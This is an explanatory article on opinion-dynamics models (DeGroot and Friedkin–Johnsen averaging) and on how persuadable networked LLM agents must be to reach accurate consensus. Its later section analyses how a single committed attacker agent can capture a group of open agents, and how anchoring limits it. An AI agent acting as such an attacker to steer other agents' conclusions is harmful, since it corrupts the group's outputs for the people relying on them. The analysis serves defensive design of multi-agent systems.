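# How persuadable AI agents must be for networks of them to converge on truth

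## How agents in a network revise their opinions

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how people or other agents in a group change their opinions when they learn what the others think. Social psychologists and statisticians developed it to describe people, engineers used the same equations to coordinate robots, and researchers now apply them to groups of AI agents. An agent here is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text, that works on a task and exchanges messages with other agents. Developers let several agents discuss a question, hoping they will correct one another's mistakes. The result depends on the agents' persuadability, which is how far an agent's opinion moves in response to the others. Agents must be willing to change their opinions to gain anything from the discussion, but if they change them too easily, they follow whichever agent insists.

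Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran typical discussions of this kind in *Who Convinced Whom?*. They gave three copies of one LLM the same question, drawn from a set of 2,400 ranging from school mathematics to moral dilemmas. In round 0, each copy answered alone. In every later round, each copy received the question again, along with all three responses from the previous round, and gave an answer. Most discussions had three of these later rounds, and those on a subset of 600 questions had twelve. For comparison, the copies also reconsidered the same questions over the same number of rounds without seeing each other's responses. This separates the effect of communication from that of extra thinking.

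A round is one step in which every agent reads and revises. The network is the set of links showing which agents read which others. In the experiment just described, every agent reads every other, but sparser networks are common. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, placed three agents in a ring, where each read only the agent before it. Their agents saw a list of symptoms and named up to five diseases, with a probability for each, over five rounds of revision. An opinion there is a set of probabilities, but the mathematics is easiest when an opinion is a single number, such as an estimate of a quantity or the probability of one diagnosis.

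### The averaging rule

The oldest and simplest rule has each agent replace its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it sees, its own included. It bears the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot, though the psychologist John French had published a special case in 1956. For a group of n agents the DeGroot update is

xᵢ(k+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(k) + wᵢ₂x₂(k) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(k)

where xᵢ(k) is the opinion of agent i after round k, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to the opinion of agent j. No weight is negative, and the weights of each agent add up to one. A weight of zero means that agent i does not see agent j, or ignores it.

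*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) illustrates the rule with three agents in a row. Agent 2, in the middle, sees both of the others, while agents 1 and 3 see only agent 2. In each round, every agent averages its own opinion with those it sees, weighting all of them equally. Suppose the opinions are probabilities for some diagnosis, starting at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. After one round, agent 1 holds (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6, agent 2 holds (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.6)/3 = 0.6, and agent 3 holds (0.3 + 0.6)/2 = 0.45. After a second round, they hold 0.6, 0.55 and 0.525. With further rounds, all three approach 0.557.

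That figure is lower than 0.6, the plain average of the first opinions, because the sceptical agent 2 has the most influential position. If we multiply the three opinions by 2, 3 and 2 and add them, the total is 3.9 in every round. Once all the agents hold the same opinion, seven times that number must also be 3.9. The final opinion is therefore a weighted average of the agents' first opinions, with weights of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. These are the agents' influence weights. French called this influence social power, and he originally designed his model to measure it.

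Averaging leads to consensus, where all agents end with the same opinion, under mild conditions. It is enough for every agent to keep some weight on its own opinion and for one agent's opinion to reach all the others, directly or through a chain of readers. Agents that give their own opinions no weight may never settle. For example, two agents that each copy the other will swap opinions forever.

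### Inertia and anchoring

One kind of stubbornness in these models is inertia, the weight an agent gives to its own current opinion in one update. In the DeGroot rule, agent i's inertia is wᵢᵢ, and its susceptibility, the weight it gives to others' opinions, is 1 − wᵢᵢ. Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022) point out in *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* that an observer can calculate susceptibility from a single update by dividing the distance the agent moved by its starting distance from the average of the opinions it saw. For example, an agent that moves from 0.6 to 0.45 after seeing an average opinion of 0.3 has a susceptibility of 0.15/0.3, or one half.

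An agent with high inertia revises its opinion slowly, and meanwhile the others move towards it. Tian and colleagues show that an agent's influence weight is proportional to its centrality in the network divided by its susceptibility. Raising agent 1's inertia from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts its susceptibility to a fifth of what it was. Its opinion then moves only from 0.9 to 0.84 in the first round, its influence weight rises from 2/7 to 2/3, and the group agrees on 0.74. Cutting agent 2's susceptibility fivefold instead leads the group to agree on about 0.39. The group reaches consensus in both cases, but the rule does not favour the agent that is right.

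The second kind of stubbornness is anchoring, the weight an agent keeps giving to its first opinion at every update. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added it to the averaging rule around 1990. With aᵢ for the anchoring of agent i, a number between zero and one, the Friedkin–Johnsen update is

xᵢ(k+1) = aᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − aᵢ)[wᵢ₁x₁(k) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(k)]

Here xᵢ(0) is the opinion that agent i formed before it read anyone else, and the bracket is the DeGroot average from before. If aᵢ is zero for everyone, the DeGroot rule returns. Otherwise each agent divides its attention in three: aᵢ goes to its first opinion, (1 − aᵢ)wᵢᵢ to its current one, and (1 − aᵢ)(1 − wᵢᵢ) to the others. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, use this three-way split for LLM agents, whose first opinion reflects their training and their instructions. (Terms vary between authors: Proskurnikov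 and Tempo call the whole of 1 − aᵢ susceptibility, although part of it goes to the agent's own current opinion.)

If the same three agents keep the same weights and each has an anchoring of 0.5, agent 1's opinion after the first round is half of its original 0.9 plus half of the average 0.6, which is 0.75. The table compares the two rules.

| | First opinion | DeGroot, round 1 | DeGroot, round 2 | DeGroot, end | Friedkin–Johnsen, round 1 | Friedkin–Johnsen, round 2 | Friedkin–Johnsen, end |
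|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.557 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.746 |
| Agent 2 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.550 | 0.557 | 0.450 | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Agent 3 | 0.600 | 0.450 | 0.525 | 0.557 | 0.525 | 0.544 | 0.546 |
| Average | 0.600 | 0.550 | 0.558 | 0.557 | 0.575 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

The anchored agents stop changing their opinions after a few rounds and still disagree. More rounds will not help, since the pull of the others on each agent now balances the pull of its own first opinion. Much weaker anchoring also leaves agents in disagreement. In a four-agent example from Proskurnikov and Tempo, one agent never moves from 0.6 and the others start at −1, −0.2 and 1. Without anchoring, all of them end at 0.6. With anchoring of between 0.21 and 0.29, the other three end at about 0.17, 0.35 and 0.67.

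*The ambiguous role of social influence on the wisdom of crowds* (Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2020) presents a related model in which agents feel a pull of strength α towards the group's average and a pull of strength β towards their own first opinion. In the long run, a share (β/(α+β))² of the original variance in opinions remains, which is a quarter when the two pulls are equal.

When agents never agree, influence weight must be defined slightly more broadly, as the share of an agent's first opinion in the average of the final opinions. For the three anchored agents, the shares are 4/13, 5/13 and 4/13, which are more even than the 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7 under plain averaging. Anchoring all agents equally therefore reduces the middle agent's advantage.

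Proskurnikov and Tempo prove that if every agent is anchored or listens, even indirectly, to one that is, then each final opinion is a weighted average of the anchored agents' first opinions. If only one agent is anchored, the whole group therefore ends at that agent's first opinion. For example, when agent 1 has an anchoring of 0.1 and the others have none, everyone ends at agent 1's first opinion, 0.9. By contrast, an inertia of 0.9 took agent 1 only two thirds of the way to full control. Lasting disagreement requires at least two anchored agents with different first opinions.

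An agent with the maximum inertia or anchoring, a value of one, never changes its opinion, so it is a committed agent. One committed agent in a group of unanchored averagers eventually brings all of them to its opinion. If two committed agents disagree, the rest end up with opinions between theirs.

These rules simplify how both people and machines revise their opinions. Tian and colleagues cite experiments in which over 80% of participants revised their estimates in a way consistent with weighted averaging. The evidence for LLMs conflicts. Abedini and colleagues report a close match with the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, while *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that averaging predicts single steps reasonably well but wrongly predicts the group's final opinions.

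### Agreement and truth

The true answer does not appear in either rule. Under both, every opinion stays within the range of the initial opinions, so if all three agents start at 0.3, they stay there whatever the true answer is. Convergence on truth is separate from consensus and more demanding, because the agents' final opinions must approach the true answer as the group grows or as evidence accumulates.

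In an experiment by Batra and colleagues, 94% to 99% of the groups that disagreed at the start were unanimous by the twelfth round of discussion, against about 36% when the agents reconsidered alone. But in the three-round discussions, on questions with a known answer, communication also made unanimous wrong answers more common, by 3.1, 3.6 and 7.4 percentage points for the three models tested. Groups that split two to one and then became unanimous settled on the original majority's view in 73% to 83% of cases. This helps when the majority is right, but when two copies of the same model have made the same mistake, the third tends to adopt it during discussion. Averaging and voting do not cancel such shared errors either.

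Unanimity among such agents is also weaker evidence than it looks. Batra and colleagues measure the correlation ρ between the agents' correctness on the same question, and count three agents as 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent voters. The agents count as three voters if they fail independently (ρ = 0) and as one if they always succeed and fail together (ρ = 1). After twelve rounds of discussion, the three agents counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reconsidering alone, so three matching answers from such a group are little more evidence than one. The models were small, with 8 to 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

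Making agents more receptive to one another can make a group less accurate. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs answer alone and then revise twice, varying only a passage in the instructions that described how the agents regard, trust or respond to one another. On questions with a known answer, the group's majority answer was usually less accurate when the passage described every relation as positive than when there was no passage. In some conditions the agents agreed more often, but were right less often when they agreed. Of the three kinds of positive relation, the one about how agents respond to each other's opinions produced the lowest share of correct agreements.

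We can measure a group's accuracy by the error of its average opinion or by the average error of its members. Suppose the diagnosis in the example is correct, so that the ideal opinion is 1, and measure error as squared distance. At the start, the average opinion is 0.6, which has an error of 0.16. The members' errors are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.22. After DeGroot averaging, everyone holds 0.557, so both measures are 0.196. The discussion has therefore reduced the members' average error while increasing the error of the group's average opinion.

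When errors are squared, the members' mean error always equals the error of their average opinion plus the variance of their opinions, which Mavrodiev and Schweitzer call group diversity. Consensus removes this variance, so it lowers the mean error unless the error of the average rises by at least as much. If a program will average the agents' answers, only the error of the average matters, and diversity does no harm. The mean error matters when each agent will act on its own opinion. Researchers disagree about whether discussion helps partly because they use different measures.

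Tian and colleagues show how the error of the average opinion depends on the agents' influence weights. If the first opinions are independent and right on average, the expected squared error of the final average is p₁²σ₁² + … + pₙ²σₙ², where pᵢ is agent i's influence weight and σᵢ² is the variance of its first opinion around the truth. If the three agents in the example are equally accurate, equal weights give an error of 0.333σ². DeGroot averaging raises it slightly, to 0.347σ², and anchoring of 0.5 for all agents keeps it at 0.337σ². With agent 1's inertia at 0.9, the error is 0.502σ², about 50% higher than with equal weights, because this one slow agent has more influence than its accuracy warrants.

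These weights determine how persuadable each agent is, and researchers have given five main answers to how they should be set. The first is that agents should be open to each other, since averaging many independent opinions cancels individual errors, provided that even the most influential agent's influence shrinks toward zero as the group grows. The second is that agents should hold on to their first opinions, because discussion tends to destroy the information each agent worked out alone. The third is to match persuadability to accuracy, so that the agents most likely to be wrong move the most. The fourth is that fresh evidence matters more than any fixed set of weights, since agents that keep learning from the world can correct a mistake they have already agreed on. The fifth, which applies to LLMs in particular, is that the model's own bias decides the outcome by shifting the group's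 average opinion, regardless of what the agents tell each other.

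## The case for open agents

If n agents make independent errors, each with variance σ², the average of their opinions has error variance σ²/n, so averaging a hundred agents' opinions cuts the typical error to a tenth of a single agent's. The case for open agents is that a network can get most of this benefit without anyone collecting the opinions in one place. Each agent repeatedly averages its opinion with those it can see, and after enough rounds every agent holds a weighted average of all the initial opinions. This works only if no agent has too much influence, because the error of an overly influential agent would dominate the average.

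### Influence weights and the error of the consensus

The consensus of DeGroot agents is p₁x₁(0) + … + pₙxₙ(0), where pᵢ is the influence weight of agent i. To find these weights, imagine an observer who arrives one round late and mistakes the opinions after round 1 for the first opinions. The group still ends at the same consensus, so p₁x₁(1) + … + pₙxₙ(1) must equal the sum above. If we write out each xᵢ(1) as the average that produced it, and compare what multiplies xⱼ(0) on the two sides, we get

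pⱼ = p₁w₁ⱼ + p₂w₂ⱼ + … + pₙwₙⱼ

An agent's influence depends on the weight that agents give it, and weight from an influential agent counts for more. Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by their incoming links, uses a closely related measure, as the economists Golub and Jackson (2010) note in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*. When all links run both ways and each agent gives equal weight to everyone it sees, an agent's influence is proportional to the number of agents it sees. The row of three agents with first opinions 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 had influence weights of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7 because they see two, three and two agents, counting themselves.

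The same sum explains why the expected squared error is p₁²σ₁² + … + pₙ²σₙ². The error of the consensus is p₁e₁ + … + pₙeₙ, where eᵢ is the error of agent i's first opinion. When we square it, cross terms such as p₁p₂e₁e₂ average zero if the first opinions are independent and right on average. For equally accurate agents, the expected squared error is smallest when every influence weight is 1/n. Agents of unequal accuracy need unequal weights. As Tian and colleagues point out, a network of equally accurate agents can therefore match the plain average of their first opinions but never beat it. The agents still benefit, because each of them ends up with an opinion close to that average.

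### How much influence is too much

Golub and Jackson study a sequence of ever larger networks, each of which reaches a consensus. The consensus approaches the truth as the number of agents grows if and only if the largest influence weight in the network shrinks to zero. They assume that the averaging converges in every network, and that the agents' first opinions are independent, right on average and confined to a fixed range, such as zero to one. One direction of the result also requires that no agent starts out almost perfectly accurate.

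This follows from the error formula. An opinion between zero and one has a variance of at most 1/4, and the influence weights add up to one, so the error variance is at most a quarter of the largest influence weight. If no agent holds more than 1% of the influence, the typical error is at most 0.05, however unequally the agents share the influence. But if one agent keeps 10% of the influence as the network grows, a tenth of its own error remains in the consensus, no matter how large the network becomes.

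This is a mild requirement. Some agents can be a thousand times as influential as others, provided the largest weight falls toward zero as the network grows. Earlier work had suggested that simple averaging would find the truth only under unrealistically strong conditions, but Golub and Jackson showed that it works in a fairly broad class of large networks.

The condition fails when a network contains a prominent group, one that stays small as the network grows and receives at least some fixed share of everyone else's attention, directly or through a chain of readers. Suppose all outsiders give at least 10% of their weight to the group. By the equation for influence weights, the group's total influence is then at least 10% of the outsiders' total influence, or at least 1/11 of the whole. Since the group has few members, at least one of them keeps a substantial influence weight as the network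 grows. A handful of agents whose messages all the others read would form such a group.

Influence can also concentrate in one agent when no agent has many readers. Golub and Jackson describe a line of agents in which each gives most of its weight to the agent before it and the rest to the agent after it. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, each agent has nine times the influence of the next. Agent 1 has no agent before it, so it gives the 0.9 to itself. In a long line, it holds about 8/9 of the total influence, although only agent 2 reads it.

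Balance and dispersion together rule out such cases. Balance means that no small group receives vastly more weight from the rest of the network than it gives back. Dispersion means that small groups spread some of their attention over the network at large. The line is balanced but lacks dispersion, since its first few agents listen almost entirely to one another.

The assumptions about first opinions are harder to satisfy than the condition on influence. If the errors of every two agents have a correlation of r, the error variance of the consensus is σ²[r + (1 − r)(p₁² + … + pₙ²)], which never falls below rσ². With a correlation of 0.5, even a very large network with equal influence is no more accurate than the average of two independent agents. This matters for copies of one LLM because they share many errors. Eger (2018), in *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion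 dynamics*, objects to the assumption that first opinions are right on average. In his model, some agents start with a bias, and the consensus generally mixes biased and unbiased opinions, so it can be far from the truth if enough agents are biased.

Another difficulty arises when only some agents start with information. In *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016), each informed agent's first opinion carries roughly the combined influence of all the agents closer to it than to any other informed agent. A few well-placed opinions may then dominate a network that would have passed Golub and Jackson's test if everyone had started with an opinion.

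### The star network

The clearest failure is the star, in which one central agent, the hub, exchanges opinions with all the others, and the others see only the hub. A coordinator that trades messages with many workers has this position. Let the hub have susceptibility s_h, spread evenly over the other agents, and let each of the others have susceptibility s_o, all of it directed at the hub. The equation for influence weights gives the hub

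p_hub = s_o / (s_o + s_h)

If all agents have the same inertia, the two susceptibilities are equal and the hub holds half of the influence, whatever the size of the network. The other n − 1 agents share the remaining half equally. For agents of equal accuracy, the error variance is then

(1/2)²σ² + (n − 1) × [1/(2(n − 1))]²σ² = (σ²/4) × n/(n − 1)

The first term, a quarter of one agent's error variance, comes from the hub alone, so adding agents does not reduce it. With 101 agents, the error variance is 0.2525σ², about 25 times the 0.0099σ² of a plain average. A star of any size is therefore less accurate than a plain average of four independent agents.

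The hub's influence depends on the ratio of its susceptibility to that of the agents around it, so reducing that influence requires a hub that is much more open than they are. Making every agent more open by the same factor does not help. In a star of 101 agents, the hub has the same influence as each other agent only if its susceptibility is 100 times theirs, for example 0.5 against 0.005. The case for openness is therefore strongest for agents that many others read. A hub that never moves takes all the influence, as does any single committed agent in a network of open agents.

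### How quickly agents agree

Nearly closed agents around an open hub reach an accurate consensus, but only after a long time. The time depends on how fast disagreement shrinks, and some patterns of disagreement shrink during averaging without changing shape. In the row of three agents, one such pattern has agent 1 above the middle agent by the same amount that agent 3 is below it. Each round halves this pattern, which is why the gap between agents 1 and 3 went from 0.3 to 0.15 and then 0.075. The only other pattern shrinks to a sixth of its size each round. These factors are eigenvalues of the table of weights wᵢⱼ. The largest eigenvalue is always one and corresponds to agreement, which averaging doesn't change.

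After a few rounds, most of the remaining disagreement is in the pattern that shrinks most slowly. The speed of agreement therefore depends on λ₂, the eigenvalue with the second-largest absolute value, and the number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to −1/log|λ₂|. The table compares three networks.

| Network | Largest influence weight | λ₂ | Rounds to halve disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
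| Star of 101 agents, all with inertia 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Star of 101 agents, hub susceptibility 0.5, others 0.005 | 1/101 | 0.995 | 138 |
| Ring of 100 agents, each averaging itself and two neighbours equally | 1/100 | 0.9987 | about 530 |

Speed and accuracy do not generally trade off, although the fast network is the inaccurate one in these examples. If all agents give equal weight to everyone, they reach the best possible average in one round. Golub and Jackson conclude that speed and accuracy are unrelated, so a network can have both, neither, or either one alone. Networks made up of inward-looking groups with few links between them typically reach agreement slowly.

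Speed matters for LLM agents because their discussions are short. Batra and colleagues, for instance, mostly used three rounds. After three rounds in the ring, an agent's opinion reflects the initial opinions of only seven agents, and its error variance is 0.19σ², against 0.01σ² for the eventual consensus. Golub and Jackson's condition concerns the eventual consensus, so it is of little use for judging opinions after a few rounds in a sparse network.

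### Counting the same information twice

Averaging also wastes information. In the row of three agents, the middle one, agent 2, holds 0.6 after round 1. This is the average of all three first opinions, and nothing agent 2 reads later adds information, so it should stop there. Under the DeGroot rule it instead moves to 0.55 in round 2, because the others' new opinions already include its own first opinion of 0.3, which it then counts again. Agent 3 could also reach 0.6 in round 2. It has seen agent 2 go from 0.3 to 0.6, and if it knows that agent 2 averaged three opinions, it can work out that agent 1's first opinion, which it cannot see, was 3 × 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.9. Instead it averages again and arrives at 0.525.

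DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". It makes an agent's influence depend on its connections as well as its accuracy, because a well-connected agent's opinions come back to the others by more routes. The paper also shows that opinions on many separate issues come to line up along a single left–right spectrum. This happens because the slowest-shrinking pattern of disagreement is the last one left on almost any issue. In the row of three, that pattern has agents 1 and 3 on opposite sides and agent 2 between them.

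If the errors follow a normal distribution and each agent weights opinions in proportion to their precision (one divided by the variance), the first round of averaging is exactly what probability theory prescribes. Repeating the rule is a mistake because the opinions are no longer independent, so some information gets counted twice. Golub and Jackson's result shows that a large network can still converge on the truth, because double counting does little harm when it inflates many small influence weights rather than a single large one. In a group of three or five agents, each influence weight is large, so the loss of accuracy remains.

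### What ideal agents would do

An ideal Bayesian agent, one that revises its probabilities exactly as probability theory requires, would never count repeated information as new evidence. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two such agents who start from the same prior probabilities must assign the same probability to an event if their probabilities for it are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's, knows that the other knows its own, and so on without end. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that such agents can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their probabilities. If each has only finitely many possible states of information, they agree after finitely many steps.

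Under this revision rule, each agent keeps a list of the situations that its evidence leaves open. When it hears the other agent's probability, it crosses out every situation in which the other would have announced a different number, and then recalculates its own. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, give an example in which two agents say 1/4 to each other, twice each, and then both say 3/4. The repeated answers are informative because in some of the situations still open, one of the agents would have been certain by then and said 0 or 1. If the agents averaged their probabilities instead, both would stay at 1/4.

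Agreement does not guarantee that the agents have used all their information. Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin, see only their own result, and estimate the probability that the two coins match. Both say 0.5 whatever they see, so they agree and learn nothing, though together they know the answer. Such cases are rare. If the coins land heads 60% of the time, an agent that sees heads says 0.6 and one that sees tails says 0.4, so the first announcement reveals what that agent saw. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that, with probability one, the agents need only one step to reach the answer they would have reached by sharing their evidence directly.

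To reason in this way, the agents need the same prior probabilities, and each must know what the other could have observed in every possible situation. They must also trust each other to be rational. If one declares itself certain, the other has to agree immediately, which would be dangerous among agents that may be overconfident or dishonest. In a larger network, an agent must also know who reads whom, or it cannot tell a repeated opinion from an independent one. Golub and Jackson cite experiments by Choi, Gale and Kariv in which people judged repeated and indirect information poorly even in three-person networks.

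An outsider also cannot easily check whether agents are reasoning properly. *Rational Dialogues* proves that any finite exchange of probabilities could come from two perfectly rational agents, provided neither contradicts a declaration of certainty. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a log of opinions alone that two agents have mishandled repetition. A log of the evidence behind each opinion would be more useful. Agents that pass on their original evidence or first opinions, labelled by source, can also avoid double counting without any of this reasoning.

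### Adding an AI aggregator

Another remedy is an aggregator, which collects everyone's opinions and reports a summary back to them. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add one to a DeGroot network. They have in mind a population of people and an AI system that developers keep retraining on what those people write, but the equations apply equally to AI agents that share a running summary. From round 1 onwards, the aggregator's output g and the agents' opinions change as follows:

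g(k+1) = c g(k) + (1 − c)[t₁x₁(k) + … + tₙxₙ(k)]

xᵢ(k+1) = (1 − rᵢ)[wᵢ₁x₁(k) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(k)] + rᵢ g(k)

Here c is the aggregator's inertia, tᵢ is agent i's share of the aggregator's training data, and rᵢ is the weight agent i gives to the aggregator's output. The first output, g(1), is the average of the agents' first opinions, weighted by tᵢ. In their first round, the agents update by ordinary averaging.

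All agents and the aggregator again reach a consensus, for which the paper derives a closed form. Write W for the table of weights wᵢⱼ, R for the diagonal table of the rᵢ, I for the identity matrix, t for the row of training shares and x(0) for the column of first opinions. The consensus is

x* = (t + zW)x(0) / (1 + z₁ + … + zₙ), with z = (1 − c) t [I − (I − R)W]⁻¹

The number zᵢ is the weight of agent i's opinion after round 1 in the consensus, relative to that of the aggregator's first output. The inverse matrix adds up all the routes by which an opinion can pass from reader to reader before it reaches the aggregator.

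Acemoglu and colleagues judge the outcome by the learning gap, the distance between the consensus and the plain average of all first opinions. The aggregator helps if it makes this gap smaller. The gap does not capture errors the agents share, since those would affect the plain average too. They then study a network with a majority and a minority group, whose members mostly read their own group. Such a network gives the majority too much influence even without an aggregator. If the majority has two thirds of the agents, and links within a group are 50 times as likely as links between groups, the majority holds 80% of the influence.

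We now add an aggregator that weights all agents equally, so two thirds of its data come from the majority. The agents that use it give it a weight of 0.5. In the model, the majority then has the following shares of influence, where the ideal is 67%.

| Who relies on the aggregator | Fast aggregator (inertia 0.1) | Slow aggregator (inertia 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 67% | 67% |
| Only the minority | 96% | 79% |
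| Only the majority | 25% | 62% |

The aggregator removes nearly all of the distortion when both groups rely on it equally. When only one group relies on it, a fast aggregator makes the distortion much worse, even though its data are perfectly representative. The group that uses it becomes more open to outside opinions while the other stays closed, so influence shifts to the closed group. A slow aggregator does less damage because it retains its first output, an average it formed before the agents influenced one another.

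The paper's main theorem generalises this pattern by showing that the aggregator's inertia has a threshold of at least 0.5. Below the threshold, almost no choice of training shares reduces the learning gap at every level of segregation and reliance in the range considered, and above it some choices do. The proof covers ranges that extend to strong segregation, with links within groups more than 40 times as likely as links between them when the majority is twice as large as the minority. The theorem applies to a designer who is uncertain about the network or everyone's reliance. A designer who knows both exactly can always find training shares that help, even for a fast aggregator.

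The aggregator's effect also depends on whose data it uses. If the majority is two thirds of the population and both groups rely on the aggregator equally, taking more than 80% of its data from the majority always increases the gap, and the gap grows with segregation. If the aggregator instead takes less than half of its data from the majority, and the groups rely on it only lightly, it helps only at intermediate levels of segregation. At low levels it overcorrects, and at high levels the groups exchange too little to offset its bias.

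Acemoglu and colleagues prefer several specialised aggregators to one general one. They suppose that each group has first-hand information about only one topic. Each topic has its own aggregator, which takes its data from the informed group, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. These aggregators improve learning on both topics at any speed, and replacing them with a single general aggregator makes learning worse on at least one topic. But the size of this advantage depends on the questionable assumption that agents who know nothing about a topic start with an opinion of zero, which the general aggregator averages in as if it were evidence. Letting uninformed agents abstain would remove much of the problem.

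## The case for agents that hold on to their first opinion

Averaging opinions works only if every agent does it. A single agent that never changes its opinion can wipe out everything the others might have learned from each other, no matter how many or how accurate they are. Anchoring defends against this because each agent keeps bringing its first opinion back into the discussion. Anchoring can also help groups of honest agents, since agents that follow one another too readily stop passing on what they know.

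### Capture by one committed agent

If one agent in a DeGroot network is committed, and every other agent reads it directly or through other agents, then every opinion in the network converges to that agent's opinion.

To prove this, let D be the largest distance between any agent's opinion and the committed agent's. Averaging cannot increase D. In a group of n agents, each opinion after n rounds is a weighted average of the opinions n rounds earlier. This average always gives some weight to the committed agent, because no chain of readers has more than n − 1 links and the committed agent's opinion doesn't change. Let δ be the smallest such weight. The committed agent is at distance zero from itself, so after n rounds the largest distance is at most (1 − δ)D. Every further n rounds shrink it by at least the same factor, so it tends to zero.

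A committed agent can eventually sway a whole group even if the agents who read it give it very little weight and most agents never read it. Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019), in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, note that an earlier proof assumed every ordinary agent trusts the stubborn one. They show that a single reader is enough if the ordinary agents can all influence each other, directly or through others. Hiding an attacker from most of the group therefore gives no lasting protection.

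Group size affects only the speed of capture. If 100 open agents and one attacker share a network, and every open agent gives equal weight to all 101 opinions, the open agents' distance from the attacker shrinks by 1/101 per round and halves in 70 rounds. With only three open agents, it shrinks by a quarter per round, and after three rounds the attacker's opinion makes up 58% of theirs. Inertia also only delays capture. If each agent keeps nine tenths of its weight on its own current opinion, capture takes about ten times as long.

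An honest agent with a small defect can do similar damage. *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (Amir, Arieli and colleagues, 2021) proves that one agent that misreads its neighbours' opinions, even very slightly each time, can move the whole group to any value, given the right pattern of misreadings.

### How anchoring limits the attacker

Abedini and colleagues derive where a fully connected network settles when the honest agents are anchored and one attacker never moves. Let a be the honest agents' anchoring, h their inertia and B the average of everyone's final opinions, including the attacker's. Once opinions have stopped changing, the Friedkin–Johnsen update gives each honest agent the final opinion

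xᵢ* = φxᵢ(0) + (1 − φ)B, with φ = a/[1 − (1 − a)h]

The number φ measures how strongly an agent's first opinion still pulls on it once opinions have settled, on a scale from zero to one. Without inertia, φ equals the anchoring. With an inertia of 0.5, an anchoring of only 0.087 gives a φ of 0.16, because the first opinion has more time to pull back an agent that moves slowly towards the others. But if the anchoring is zero, φ is zero at any inertia below one.

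Now let there be n honest agents with an average first opinion of x̄, and an attacker with opinion y, and let all agents have equal weight. Adding up the final opinions gives

(n + 1)B = y + n[φx̄ + (1 − φ)B]

and therefore

B = (y + nφx̄)/(1 + nφ)

The attacker counts as one agent, and the honest agents together count as nφ agents. The attacker's influence weight is 1/(1 + nφ). Without anchoring this equals one, which is the capture theorem again. With 100 honest agents, a φ of just 0.01 halves it, and a φ of 0.16 reduces it to 1/17. Adding honest agents now helps as well, since for any fixed φ above zero the attacker's influence weight falls towards zero as the group grows. (An attacker at the hub of a star keeps much more influence.)

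### The best level of anchoring

Anchoring has a cost, because an agent that holds on to its first opinion also holds on to the error in it. The equilibrium formula lets us weigh this cost against the protection. Suppose that 100 honest agents make independent errors of variance σ², and that the attacker's opinion is 3σ from the truth. Set the truth at zero and write λ for the attacker's influence weight. The expected squared error of an honest agent's final opinion is then

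(1 − φ)²λ²y² + σ²[φ² + 2φ(1 − φ)(1 − λ)/n + (1 − φ)²(1 − λ)²/n]

The y² term is the damage the attacker does, and it falls as φ rises. The φ² term is the agent's own error, which it would have averaged away if it had been open to other agents' opinions. The remaining terms are small because they come from averaging over many agents. The table gives errors in units of σ².

| Pull of the first opinion (φ) | Attacker's influence weight | Error with the attacker | Error without an attacker |
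|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 2.2 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.012 |
| 0.16 | 0.059 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 1 | 1 |

The best level of anchoring, φ, is zero without an attacker and about 0.16 with one. With an attacker and φ at that value, the error is 0.056σ², of which the attacker causes 0.022σ², and the typical honest agent ends up less than a quarter as far from the truth as it would be alone.

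For a large group and a small φ, the error is roughly φ²σ² + y²/(nφ)² + σ²/n. This is smallest when φ is the square root of d/n, where d is the attacker's distance from the truth in units of σ. The best anchoring therefore rises with the attacker's distance and falls as the group grows. The rule gives 0.17 for the example above, but it overshoots in small groups. These are the exact values:

| Honest agents | Attacker's distance | Best φ | Error (units of σ²) |
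|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3σ | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 3σ | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1σ | 0.09 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 3σ | 0.16 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 10σ | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 3σ | 0.05 | 0.0065 |

LLM agents often work in groups as small as the one in the first row. Three honest agents facing such an attacker do best if they mostly ignore the discussion, and even then they remove only a third of the error they would have had alone.

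A designer rarely knows whether there will be an attacker. In the group of 100, a φ of 0.16 gives a lower expected error than no anchoring once the chance of an attack exceeds about 0.3%, because capture increases the error far more than anchoring does. If the chance is 1%, the best φ is about 0.05, which gives an expected error of 0.015σ², compared with 0.10σ² for no anchoring.

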